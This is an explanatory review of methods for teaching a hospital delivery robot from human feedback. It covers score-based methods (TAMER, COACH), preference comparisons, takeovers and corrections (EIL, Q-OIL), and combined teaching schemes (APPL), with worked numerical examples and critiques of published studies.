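The original TAMER used a weighted sum of features that somebody had to choose. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with a neural network that worked from the screen images of the Atari game Bowling. This is the US Army Research Laboratory system that Conant described.

A network normally needs far more data than a person can provide by pressing buttons, so the researchers reduced the amount it had to learn. Before any human training, they trained part of the network on random play to compress the two latest screens (51,200 pixels) into 100 numbers. They also stored every score and reused it many times. The trainers gave a score about once every 25 frames, and the program updated itself from stored scores every 10 frames.

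Nine people each practised giving feedback for ten minutes, then trained a new player for 15 minutes, giving around 1,000 scores. On average, the players overtook their trainers after seven minutes and beat a professional game tester after 15, so at least in this game, people could judge shots better than they could play them. Two standard deep reinforcement learning programs learned nothing useful in the same time.

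That result was striking in 2017, but a bowling game is very different from a hospital corridor. The player had four possible actions, the trainer could see all of the program's input, and nothing in the game reacted to being approached. A bad throw lost a few points, and the next throw started from the same place.

Timing would also be a problem, because Deep TAMER applied each score to everything that happened between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. A robot that chooses an action every 0.1 seconds would take 38 actions in that window and, at 0.4 metres per second, cover about a metre and a half. A "bad" meant only for the last 15 centimetres would therefore count equally against the whole approach.

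### When the trainer stops praising

TAMER treats a score as a measure of how good an action is, regardless of how the robot usually behaves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) used a virtual dog to show that people don't score that way. Online participants watched the dog walk to a goal three times and scored each step from −50 to 50. On the third walk, every participant's dog avoided the forbidden squares but took a roundabout route.

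The first step of that walk was the same for every participant. On average, people whose dog had previously walked straight through the forbidden squares gave it +9.8, those whose dog had taken the roundabout route gave it −18.3, and those whose dog had taken the best route gave it −10.8. The participants were scoring improvement as well as the step itself. Knox and Stone had suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves, and had recommended a predictor that could adapt as their feedback changed.

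TAMER can still go wrong when a trainer's feedback changes over time. Suppose the delivery robot can either wait at the queue or edge forward. The nurse rewards waiting with bursts of presses that add up to +4, and TAMER learns to predict 4 for waiting. It predicts 2 for edging forward, which it learned in emptier corridors. Once the robot waits reliably, she gives it only a single +1 now and then, and TAMER treats each one as evidence that waiting is worth 1. If each press moves the prediction halfway to 1, it falls from 4 to 2.5 and then to 1.75. That is below the 2 for edging forward, so the robot starts edging forward after being praised twice for waiting. If the nurse had stopped pressing entirely, the prediction would have stayed at 4, because TAMER doesn't update when it gets no feedback.

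MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real robot. They rewarded it heavily for staying still near a ball, and later a single weaker reward for staying made it drive off.

Their alternative, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), reads feedback as a comment on the current policy. A positive score means "do this more often than you do now", and a negative one means "do it less":

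change in policy = step size × feedback × direction that makes the action more likely

Under this rule, a weak +1 for waiting still makes waiting more likely, and silence changes nothing. The rule suits a trainer who scores each action by its *advantage*, which is how much better it is than the robot's average behaviour in that situation. Suppose waiting is worth 10 and edging forward is worth 4. If the robot waits half the time, its average is 7, so waiting has an advantage of 3. If it waits nine times in ten, its average is 9.4 and the advantage is only 0.6. When it always waits, the advantage is zero, so the trainer is right to stop praising it.

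COACH taught a small wheeled TurtleBot five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. The robot chose among five actions every 33 milliseconds. However, the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who knew how to use the method well, and there were no people for the robot to avoid. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to learn from raw pixels in Minecraft.

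COACH isn't right for every trainer either. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that it could behave suboptimally under all three kinds of feedback they analysed, including advantage. They proved that a modified version converges for all three.

The hospital team would probably get both kinds of scoring from different people. A nurse who has watched the robot all week will tend to score its improvement, which suits COACH. A visitor seeing it for the first time can only compare it with how they think a robot should behave, which is closer to what TAMER assumes. The team should record who gave each score and be wary of pooling the scores.

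### Choosing between two clips

Preference comparisons avoid some of these problems because the nurse doesn't have to decide what +1 means or press at the right moment. The clips she compares can come from recordings or simulation, so nobody has to stand in front of a robot while it drives badly.

To learn from her choices, a program needs a rule that connects them to a reward function. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If clip A has a total reward of R_A and clip B has R_B, then

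P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance of either choice. Suppose people prefer the crossing near the back of the queue to the one near the counter 80% of the time. The odds are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, so

R_A − R_B = ln 4 = 1.39

Apart from the reversed sign, this is the same calculation that turned the nurse's nine-to-one choice of paths into a cost difference of 2.20. Training adjusts the reward function until its reward gaps fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

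A team can also check the model's predictions. If people prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to a third clip C 80% of the time, the reward gap between A and C should be 2.77, and people should prefer A to C about 94% of the time. If they don't, a single reward number per clip is too simple to represent their preferences.

An 80% preference, like an average rating, can hide disagreement. The formula gives a reward gap of 1.39 whether everybody mildly favours the back of the queue or a fifth of them strongly object to it. When choices are unanimous, training will keep widening the gap unless something limits it, because no finite gap gives a probability of 100%.

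The choice also applies to the whole clip, but the robot needs a reward for each decision. At ten decisions a second, a ten-second clip contains 100. The 1.39 could be spread evenly over all 100 or come entirely from the moment the robot brushed past somebody's heels.

In October 2026, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues tried two remedies for this in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They asked people to give reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness", and trained the reward model to predict the reasons as well. They also tried smoothing, which penalises the model for giving very large rewards or changing them abruptly from one moment to the next. The human data consisted of 350 comparisons between clips of a simulated off-road vehicle.

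The researchers trained policies on a mixture of the learned reward and a hand-written task reward, then had three people compare the results without knowing which policy was which. When the learned reward had the larger of two weights, the raters favoured the policy based on choices alone in 23.1% of comparisons, the one that added reasons in 66.6%, the one that added smoothing in 81.8%, and the one that added both in 80.0%. The policy that added only smoothing also had the highest success rate, 81.7%, compared with 73.3% for the one that added both.

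Reasons helped a lot when the reward was unsmoothed but hardly at all once it was smoothed. Smoothing takes none of the nurse's time, so the team should try it first. But the simulator contained only fixed obstacles, and reasons could matter more around people, where "too close" and "too fast" require different changes.

### HALO and SPLC

Comparing clips takes time, so researchers have looked for faster ways to get rankings. In *HALO*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025) showed people frames from a robot's camera and asked yes-or-no questions about whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in immediate danger or behaving badly. Annotators could carry the same answers forward until the scene changed, which let them cover about 107,000 frames from SCAND.

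They also labelled 33,000 frames from 116 recordings of their own. About 100 of the recordings were short clips in which the robot would have collided with something or behaved unsafely if it had continued. These clips supply some of the near-misses that SCAND lacks because its drivers were careful.

A formula then turned the human annotators' answers into a ranking of possible actions, so nobody compared two actions directly. It put the driver's action first and ranked the others by how close they were to it, favouring any direction that the annotator had approved. If the annotator reported danger, a slower, sharply turning action ranked first instead. The reward model learned from these rankings through an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that handles more than two options.

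The researchers used the same learning method to train one policy on HALO's reward and another on a hand-written reward. They ran both policies on a real Husky robot, along with DWA, a standard geometric planner. DWA and the hand-written-reward policy used a laser scanner, while the HALO policy had only a camera. Each percentage in the table comes from ten trials, and success meant reaching the goal without a collision.

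| Scene with pedestrians | Geometric planner | Hand-written reward | HALO reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor crossing | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Pavement in low light | **100%** | 10% | 90% |
| Hallway with glass walls | 0% | 0% | **80%** |

HALO clearly beat the hand-written reward in the last two scenes. It clearly beat the planner only in the hallway, where the laser scanner failed to detect the glass.

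These results measure whether the robot reached its goal. They don't show that people liked how it behaved, and no pedestrian rated it. The questions are mostly about what the robot *can* do, so an annotator might answer that it can speed up even if that would startle someone. In low light, the HALO policy in the table took fairly direct routes and often passed closer to pedestrians than a planner that used the same reward, though that planner succeeded in only seven of ten trials. Seneviratne and colleagues also report that the robot sometimes avoided an obstacle and then turned into it once the obstacle was out of view.

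Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, published in July 2026, removed the human judges altogether. Their program compares two short stretches of simulated driving by fixed rules:

- If only one stretch contains a collision, the other wins, with a label of 0.9 to 0.1.
- Otherwise, the stretch that gets closer to the goal wins, with a label of about 0.7 to 0.3.
- Time spent dangerously close to pedestrians shifts that second label by less than 0.1 either way.

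The last rule is too weak to change the winner. A stretch that makes slightly more progress wins by at least 0.6 to 0.4, even if the robot spends the whole stretch in someone's danger zone. At the coffee queue, edging forward without touching anyone would always beat waiting. The rules mostly reward progress without collisions, although Chen and colleagues describe them as quantifying broad social norms. They are in effect another hand-written reward, because someone had to choose the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1.

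They trained policies on 2,000 of these comparisons and tested them in 500 simulated runs among six pedestrians. The table shows success rates with three methods of offline reinforcement learning, which trains only on recorded driving.

| Learning method | Hand-written reward | Reward from human labels | SPLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 93.4% | 93.2% | **94.6%** |
| CQL | 36.4% | 82.6% | **95.4%** |
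| TD3BC | 82.4% | 62.2% | **90.6%** |

With IQL, SPLC's lead over the human-labelled reward is seven runs in 500, which could easily be chance. Its leads with the other two methods are much too large to be chance. With TD3BC, however, the human-labelled reward resulted in slightly fewer collisions than SPLC, 7.0% against 7.4%.

Chen and colleagues blame the human-labelled reward's poorer results on the subjectivity of annotators. Their test can't show whether this is right, because it measured success, collisions and time, which are close to what SPLC's rules reward. A policy that waited politely would look slower on these measures, and the team didn't ask people which robot they preferred. They also ran the IQL version on a real TurtleBot4, which reached its goal past five pedestrians without a collision, but they report no success rate. The SPLC results are good evidence that consistent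 labels help a robot reach its goal, but they provide very little evidence about whether it behaves politely.

### Feedback that people choose to give

If the judges are real people, a team has to decide when to ask them. It could prompt them at regular intervals, which gives a steady supply of data, or let them press a button when they have something to say. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two methods in an experiment.

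Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sorted the contents of crates by colour in a simulated workshop. A humanoid robot brought them unsorted crates and carried the sorted ones to a conveyor belt, crossing the paths of two other robots. It followed a scripted navigation program and stopped if it came within a metre of anybody. The session lasted up to 15 minutes.

People answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down on a feedback form. One group of 23 could open the form whenever they liked. For the other 21, it appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. Afterwards, everyone filled in questionnaires about how safe they felt, how demanding the work was and how much control they had.

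People who chose when to respond did so an average of 5.24 times, compared with 9.22 times for those who were prompted. On these measures alone, prompting looks better because it drew more responses without noticeably increasing workload or the time people spent on each form.

But the voluntary feedback tracked perceived safety better. The researchers modelled how the share of thumbs-up in each group varied with how safe each person later said they had felt. The link was stronger in the voluntary group by an estimated 1.0 on the model's scale (95% credible interval 0.13 to 1.9), so there probably is a difference, but it could be anywhere from slight to very large.

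The prompted answers were 93% positive, compared with 78% of the voluntary ones. Multiplying the average number of answers per person by the share that were negative gives about 0.6 complaints per person in the prompted group and 1.2 in the voluntary group. So the voluntary group probably complained more in total, even though it responded much less. The extra answers from prompting were mostly thumbs-up, which are little help to a team trying to find out what the robot does wrong.

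Coroiu and colleagues suggest that a prompt comes too late. Someone who felt uneasy when the robot passed may have no complaint about what it is doing a minute later. TAMER's time window addresses a related problem, which is matching feedback to the behavior that caused it. A voluntary press tends to come soon after its cause, whereas a prompt after every third crate comes at a time unrelated to the robot's mistakes.

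The prompts in this experiment may also have been unusually bad. They appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which the researchers acknowledge could have encouraged positive answers. Asking whether the distance was "sufficient" could have had the same effect, because the robot always stopped automatically before hitting anyone. A prompt straight after a close pass, asking "Did that make you uncomfortable?", might work as well as voluntary feedback or better.

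A more basic limit is that each person rated their safety only once, at the end, so the perceived-safety result can only compare one person with another. The voluntary feedback was therefore better at showing who had felt unsafe than at showing when, which is what a robot needs to detect. The researchers did examine individual moments by calculating how close the robot had come to a collision in the five seconds before each response. On that measure, the difference between the groups was weak, at 0.16, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.35 that just includes zero.

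The researchers also didn't train a robot on either set of feedback, so nobody knows which would have produced better behaviour. The participants were staff at a German research institute for AI safety, with an average age of 33, and may have been more comfortable with robots than hospital visitors would be. The researchers excluded four more people who completed the experiment without giving any feedback. These people were presumably mostly in the voluntary group, since everyone in the other group got prompts. Excluding them hides the main weakness of voluntary feedback, that some people never give any.

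The hospital team should put a button within easy reach of the queue, let people press it whenever they like, and save the few seconds of driving before each press. The team should not count silence as approval, because a frightened visitor may walk away without pressing the button. A few prompts would help the team hear from those visitors, as long as they come right after the robot has passed someone closely and not on a fixed schedule.

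## Correct the robot while it works

If a teacher only scores an action as "bad", the robot has to find a better one by trying others, possibly in front of the same people. A correction supplies the better action, and it covers the situations where this robot errs. The nurse's demonstrations mostly missed those situations because she drove well. In a 2009 study, Argall and colleagues had a teacher correct the poor stretches of a robot's run. The robot then performed as well as or better than one whose teacher had recorded more demonstrations instead.

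### Taking the controls

In DAgger, an expert labels every state the robot reaches while the robot keeps driving. In a later version, Human-Gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the expert watches, takes the controls when the robot goes wrong and hands them back once it has recovered. The policy then trains on the expert's stretches of driving. Taking over is easier for the nurse than labeling, because she can see what her steering does. A system called APPLI uses takeovers to tune a geometric planner rather than to train a policy.

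HG-DAgger discards everything the robot did while the expert was only watching. In 2020, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, proposed Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which uses those stretches too. It sorts each run into three groups:

- Good enough: the robot's driving while the expert leaves it alone. She might have driven differently, but she didn't mind enough to step in.
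- Bad: the last stretch of the robot's driving before a takeover.
- Recovery: the expert's own driving.

EIL then learns a value function, Q(s, a), which scores action a in state s. The score is a cost, so the policy takes the action with the lowest one. Each group puts a constraint on the scores, with a threshold B that the researchers set to 0:

good enough: Q(s, a) ≤ B

bad: Q(s, a) > B

recovery: Q(s, expert's action) < Q(s, any other action)

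Training penalises each violation by its size. Suppose Q gives driving forward a score of −0.3 at one metre from the coffee queue, and the nurse takes over there. The score should be above 0, so the penalty is 0.3 and training raises the score. She then brakes in a state where Q gives braking 0.4 and driving forward 0.1. Braking should have the lower score, so the penalty increases by the difference, 0.3, and training moves the two scores towards each other until braking has the lower one.

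HG-DAgger uses only the recovery constraint. Spencer and colleagues prove that its policy can copy recoveries almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them. Such a robot might drive too close behind people every time and then brake well. EIL can learn to avoid situations that need a recovery, even if the supervisor has only a stop button and never demonstrates one.

The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to take a sharp right turn without colliding. The car planned about three metres ahead in 15 steps, so they labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. The table shows how many samples each method needed to avoid collisions reliably and how the final policy behaved.

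| Driver | Expert samples | Total samples | Jerkiness | Average distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | never succeeded in 1,680 | 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human expert | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

EIL learned the turn from about a minute of expert control. HG-DAgger needed less, but its car weaved because most of its training data showed the expert steering sharply away from a wall. EIL also trained on the smooth stretches where the expert did not intervene. In simulation, EIL needed fewer expert samples and fewer total samples than the other methods.

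All the learned policies drove much closer to obstacles than the human did. EIL only aims to drive well enough that the expert doesn't step in. That is fine around walls, but a robot that learns to pass hospital visitors at the smallest distance the nurse will tolerate passes them closer than she would, and perhaps closer than they would like.

The experiment had no pedestrians and one expert, whom the researchers told to step in as consistently as possible. *Expert Intervention Learning* (EIL; Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) added a simulated driving test in which the supervisor was an erratic neural network that often scored similar-looking scenes very differently. In that test, EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) model how a person decides to step in, and report learning a policy from a handful of takeovers.

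### Pushing the arm

Someone sitting beside a robot arm can simply push it. Many arms give way and then return to their original path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated the push as evidence that the robot had the wrong reward function. Their 2017 method works like this:

1. The robot plans the path with the highest reward under its current weights.
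2. When somebody pushes, the program bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and assumes that the person wanted the bent path.
3. It compares the features of the two paths and adjusts each weight.
4. The robot plans again and carries on with the task.

The adjustment in step 3 is

new weight = old weight + α × (feature on bent path − feature on planned path)

where α sets how much the robot learns from one push. Suppose an arm is carrying a cup past a seated patient. Its reward is 1 × clearance − 3 × length, both in metres. The planned path is 1.0 metre long and leaves the patient 0.3 metres of clearance, for a reward of 0.3 − 3.0 = −2.7. She pushes the arm away, and the bent path is 1.1 metres long with 0.5 metres of clearance. Under the old weights it scores −2.8, which is why the robot hadn't chosen it. With α = 5:

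clearance weight = 1 + 5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 2

length weight = −3 + 5 × (1.1 − 1.0) = −2.5

The planned path now scores −1.9 and the bent path −1.75, so the robot switches to giving her more room.

Ten people tried this on a real arm that was tilting a cup, carrying it too high or moving it over a laptop. They pushed it with less force and for less time than an arm that returned to its path. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other arm. But they didn't find it easier to predict, and predictability matters to someone sitting next to it. The researchers had given the robot the relevant features in advance and shown participants the path they should aim for. The study is good evidence that a push can convey a preference, but it doesn't test whether the robot can work out an unfamiliar one.

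In the worked example, the patient wanted more room, but the push also made the path longer, so the robot learned to penalize length less. It may now take needless detours when nobody is around. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) call this unintended learning and adapt the method to reduce it. One remedy is to update only the weight of the feature that changed most. Here that would leave the length weight at −3, and the robot would still choose the wider path.

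### Moving the furniture instead

Sometimes a push can't show which object matters. If a cup stands next to a laptop and somebody drags the arm away from both, the robot can't tell which one it should have avoided. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes keeping the robot's motion fixed and changing the scene. The program replays the motion while the person moves objects around in a virtual scene until the motion becomes acceptable. If moving the laptop makes it acceptable, the laptop must have been the problem, since nothing else changed.

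The researchers tested four learning models on the cup-and-laptop scene. None learned from corrections to the robot's path that only the laptop mattered. When trained on scene edits, a model that used each object's position relative to the robot's hand came close to the right answer, while two more flexible models learned to avoid too wide an area. The flexible models did better at another task, learning that the arm should avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so nobody yet knows whether ordinary users would find editing scenes natural.

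The hospital team can't reposition real visitors in a corridor, but it could try this with simulated ones. The nurse could replay a crossing in which the robot passes between two people talking, then move the pair aside together until the crossing looked polite. That might teach the robot about the relationship between them, which distance alone doesn't capture. The published tests involved only objects on a table.

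### What the timing of a correction adds

EIL treats everything in its "bad" stretch as equally bad. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, November 2026) turns the same moments into preference comparisons. It ranks each moment before the correction slightly above the next, because the supervisor's opinion of the robot was presumably falling until she stepped in. After the correction, it ranks her path above the one the robot was about to take. Neither comparison assumes that her path is the best possible.

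Wang and Fitzgerald tested this on 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a robot arm. Comparisons from after the correction were best for inferring where the person wanted the object to go, while those from before it were best for predicting when the correction would come, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds. Learning from both worked well on both tasks, including for people whose corrections weren't in the training data.

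A delivery robot that could predict an imminent takeover might slow down before the nurse had to act, but no robot has yet acted on what the program learned. At 0.4 metres per second, a robot travels 36 centimetres during a prediction error of 0.9 seconds. The prediction test also used only runs that ended in a correction and gave the program the correct goal. A robot in use couldn't count on either condition. Wang and Fitzgerald left out corrections from the last tenth of a movement, so the results offer little evidence about corrections that late.

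### Approving actions in advance

A takeover happens after the robot has started to go wrong. In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019), the teacher judges an action before the robot takes it. A small humanoid robot helped children aged eight to ten with a touchscreen game about which animals eat what. It had 655 possible actions, including offering encouragement, repeating the rules and moving an animal towards its food.

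At first, the teacher chose every action on a tablet. The robot soon began proposing actions based on what she had done in similar situations. She could confirm a proposal, cancel it or choose something else. If she did nothing, the robot carried out its proposal after a short delay. Confirming an action made the robot more likely to propose it in similar situations, and cancelling made it less likely.

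The study had 75 children in three groups of 25. One group played with a robot that gave no help during the game, one with the supervised robot, and one with a robot that used the finished policy on its own. The same teacher, a psychology PhD student who didn't know how the learning worked, supervised all 25 sessions in the second group. That took a little over three hours.

After a child fed an animal, the autonomous robot waited about as long as she had before congratulating, encouraging or giving a hint, although it used some actions more or less often than she did. Children with the supervised or autonomous robot discovered more of the correct food links during the game than children with the passive one. But they didn't learn more. On a scale where 1 means learning everything they hadn't known before, the average gains were 0.12 with the passive robot, 0.11 with the supervised one and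 0.14 with the autonomous one. The researchers didn't compare these robots with one following a hand-written or random policy, so some of the benefit may come from having any active robot.

Senft and colleagues expected the teacher's work to shrink as the robot improved, but the numbers of proposals she accepted, proposals she refused and actions she started herself all stayed roughly constant over the 25 sessions. She still reported that the work got easier, and she began typing notes on a laptop at the start of sessions. The note-taking could be a sign of a lighter workload or of less attention.

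Her diary helps explain the constant numbers. The robot made proposals so often that she couldn't consider each one. Early on, she was cancelling everything to be safe, and in session 13 she noted that she had been "auto-skipping" good suggestions. In the published first minute of the 23rd child's game, the robot made eight proposals and she accepted two. She also put off a congratulation, then ordered one herself 1.5 seconds later. Since a cancellation counts against an action, a busy teacher can end up training the robot not to do things she approves of.

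She took between 0.9 and 6.1 seconds to respond to the proposals in that minute. At 0.4 metres per second, the delivery robot would travel 0.36 to 2.4 metres in that time, so the nurse couldn't approve its individual movements. She could approve a plan, such as crossing behind the fourth person in the queue, while the robot waits. Emergency braking should never need approval. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues make a similar point about cars in *From Evaluating to Teaching* and suggest different approval rules for different kinds of action.

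### Late takeovers

EIL assumes that the expert steps in as soon as the robot's behaviour stops being good enough. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues checked when people really step in (*Q-OIL*, November 2026). They recorded about 200,000 steps while eight people supervised a simulated robot on three handling tasks. The robot's actions just before a takeover were hardly any worse than its actions at other times. People tended to step in when the robot had made no progress for a while.

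People also wait longer to correct a robot that fails more often. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people watched an arm put coloured shapes into matching holes. For half of them, the arm was heading for failure in 75% of trials, and for the other half, in 25%. When the arm moved in a direct or easily readable way, people corrected the better robot with about 15% of its path left and the worse one with about 4% left. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a good robot and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. If the same is true in the corridor, people will take over latest at the start of training, when the robot most needs correction.

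Late corrections also put wrong labels in the training data. Suppose the delivery robot should slow down two metres from the queue but keeps going at 0.5 metres per second, and the nurse takes over at half a metre, three seconds late. If EIL labels the last 1.5 seconds before she takes over as bad, it labels the first half of the bad approach as good enough. A longer window would fix this case but would label good driving as bad whenever she took over promptly.

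Correcting a robot late matters more beside people than on a racetrack or at a workbench. A late correction to an arm means a shape lands in the wrong hole, but if the nurse corrects the delivery robot late, a visitor has already jumped back or been hit. The visitor becomes uncomfortable well before a collision is close, so a supervisor who watches only for collisions will be late every time. The recording of a late correction is also less useful, because it shows how to get away from a frightened person and not how to avoid frightening one. For remote operators, the video link adds further delay.

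Late takeovers are fairly easy to spot in the logs. People are already very close to the robot when the nurse takes over, and she often brakes hard or turns sharply in the first second. The team can ask her to step in earlier. They can also review the recording with her to mark where the trouble began.

### Other ways corrections go wrong

People can also correct the robot too often. In the shape-sorting study, they corrected 9.8% of the better robot's successful movements, compared with 2.0% of the worse robot's. Spencer and colleagues found in simulation that an expert who steps in too readily has to do more work for the same result, because the robot never gets far enough into trouble to learn from it. Signs of over-correction are takeovers that stay frequent as the robot improves, or a robot that starts to weave. A supervisor may also take over because the robot has stalled, as Teegavarapu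 and colleagues observed. At the coffee queue, a supervisor could mistake polite waiting for a stall and take over, and EIL would then label the waiting as bad.

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections were worse than their demonstrations, and that the finished policy often solved the task differently. Their method, Q-OIL, therefore treats a correction as a hint about what to try, adding a small bonus to the reward for corrected actions. It applies the bonus only to those actions, because if the bonus also raised the value of the moments leading up to them, the robot would learn to get into trouble so that somebody would rescue it. Q-OIL achieved success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods in simulation and on real robots.

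Supervisors who stop paying attention are harder to detect, because a missed correction looks the same as approval. People in the shape-sorting study didn't correct 11.3% of the failures the worse robot was about to make, and 2.8% of the better robot's. The study didn't measure attention, so some may have watched closely but misjudged the movement. Its researchers conclude that silence is a less reliable sign of approval with the better robot, but those rates suggest the opposite. Over 64 trials, they imply about five missed failures among 21 uncorrected trials for the worse robot, and fewer than one among 44 for the better robot. The hospital team can check the laser log for close passes without a takeover. If there are many, it should stop counting the nurse's silence as approval.

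A robot can also learn the wrong lesson from someone else's mistake. The teacher in the tutoring study reported making a few errors, which she could delete from the robot's memory with a button. The study had no way to repair their effect on the child, and the researchers later suggested that the robot should be able to apologise. In the corridor, a bystander might make the mistake. If a child runs out and the nurse grabs the controls, EIL will label the good driving just before that as bad, and the robot may become too cautious at that spot for no obvious reason. A "not the robot's fault" button would let the robot learn from the nurse's recovery without treating the driving before it as bad.

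## Combine the kinds of teaching

Corrections work best on a robot that already gets most things right. If the delivery robot fails at every crossing, the nurse has to drive it the whole way, and she might as well record demonstrations. Scores require a robot that starts out even better. A score of "bad" helps only if the robot has something better to try, and the robot learns very little when someone chooses between two clips of it stuck against a wall.

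Teams therefore usually start with demonstrations to reach passable behaviour. They then use corrections to remove frequent errors, and scores or comparisons for fine adjustments, such as how long to wait before edging forward. In *π∗0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence describes training robot arms through a similar sequence of instruction, coaching and practice. The company says demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

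### Four ways to teach one robot

APPL (Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning), a family of methods from 2020 and 2021, comes closest to a controlled comparison of these signals. In *APPL*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2021) taught a wheeled Jackal robot through demonstrations, takeovers, scores and simulated trials.

All four methods leave the driving to DWA, the geometric planner in the HALO comparison. The planner simulates a range of speeds and turning rates a short way ahead, scores each for progress and distance from obstacles, and picks the best. Teaching changes only eight of its settings, including the top speed, the number of movements it tries and the size of the margin around obstacles:

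cloned policy: action = π(state)

APPL: settings = π(state), then action = planner(state, settings)

This preserves collision checking, because the planner still simulates every movement. A badly taught robot might choose an unsuitable top speed, but the planner will reject any movement it predicts will hit something.

However, it doesn't preserve appropriate behaviour around people. The default settings in *APPLE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) have a top speed of 0.5 metres per second and a margin of 0.30 metres. One group of settings learned from takeovers raised the top speed to 1.91 metres per second, and another cut the margin to 0.02 metres. Those settings help in a maze, but the hospital team would need to restrict them before the robot drove near people.

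The four methods choose settings in different ways:

- Demonstration (APPLD): A person drives the whole course. A program splits the recording where the driving changes, then searches for the settings that make the planner drive most like the person in each stretch. The search took about eight hours on a laptop.
- Takeover (APPLI): The person drives only the stretches that the robot does badly. The robot uses the new settings when it is confident that it is somewhere similar, and the default settings elsewhere.
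- Score (APPLE): The person presses a button when the robot drives badly. The program learns which of several existing groups of settings would get the best score in each place.
- Simulated trial (APPLR): A program tries out settings in 250 simulated courses, with a reward for fast progress and a penalty for getting close to obstacles. Nobody teaches it.

Army Research Laboratory's *Soldiers could teach future robots how to outperform humans* (2020) gives an example of the first method. A driver using a game controller slowed the robot down in a tight corridor, and it learned to lower its top speed and use more computation in similar places. It then got through other tight corridors where it had failed before.

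The table gives the average time in seconds to finish each physical course, over five runs. The researchers used time instead of a success rate because a robot that gets stuck or backs up takes longer. On courses A and B, they counted a stuck robot as taking 200 seconds.

| Course | Teaching given there | Default planner | Demonstration | Takeover | Score | Simulated trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
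| A | demonstration, takeover | 134.0 | 78.0 | **70.6** | – | – |
| B | none | 109.2 | 62.0 | **59.0** | – | – |
| C | takeover, score | 143.1 | – | 79.8 | **75.2** | – |
| D | none | 150.5 | – | 86.4 | **83.9** | – |
| E | demonstration | 72.8 | 43.2 | – | – | **34.4** |
| F | takeover | 56.9 | 38.1 | **37.0** | – | 57.5 |
| G | score | 109.2 | 90.6 | 88.8 | **76.4** | 103.4 |

Takeover led by a statistically significant margin on courses A and B, as did simulated trial on E and score on G. The differences between score and takeover on C and D were not significant, nor was the difference between takeover and demonstration on F (p = 0.45). On 50 simulated courses held back from training, simulated trial averaged 22.4 seconds, compared with 26.3 for the default planner, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

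Even the significant results aren't enough to rank the four methods. For instance, the score method had an advantage on course G, because the robot had received scores on that course but takeovers only on course F.

The result on A and B is more informative, because four short takeovers did better than a demonstration of the whole course. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the driver was too cautious in places where the planner was already doing well, and that the robot copied this caution. But the obstacle courses had no crowds, and the researchers judged the robot by its speed. The cautious full demonstration might well have worked better than the takeovers if the robot had been learning to drive beside a queue of visitors.

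Two of the four takeovers rescued the robot from failures, and the other two improved slow or jerky driving. The researchers tested the resulting settings on 300 simulated courses. The robot was significantly faster than the default planner on 44% of the courses when it learned from all four takeovers, but on only 6% when it learned from the rescues alone. Similarly, a robot may still behave impolitely if a nurse steps in only to prevent collisions.

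Courses F and G were used to test the methods in sequence. The robot started with simulated training, then received a demonstration, takeovers and scores from different users on different courses. On course G, its time fell from 103.4 seconds with simulated training alone to 90.6, 88.8 and 76.4 as the researchers added each kind of teaching. They then used the taught policies to guide another round of simulated training, which produced a single policy that took 81.6 seconds. These results are encouraging for staged teaching, but the researchers didn't try the stages in another order.

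*APPLE* provides better evidence for the order. Wang and colleagues found that learning from scores typically failed unless the robot had reasonably good settings to choose from. Most of the settings they used came from earlier takeovers, and with these, half an hour of scoring was enough to match the takeover method. One of the researchers did all the scoring, and the program counted his silence as approval.

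### Instructions and scores together

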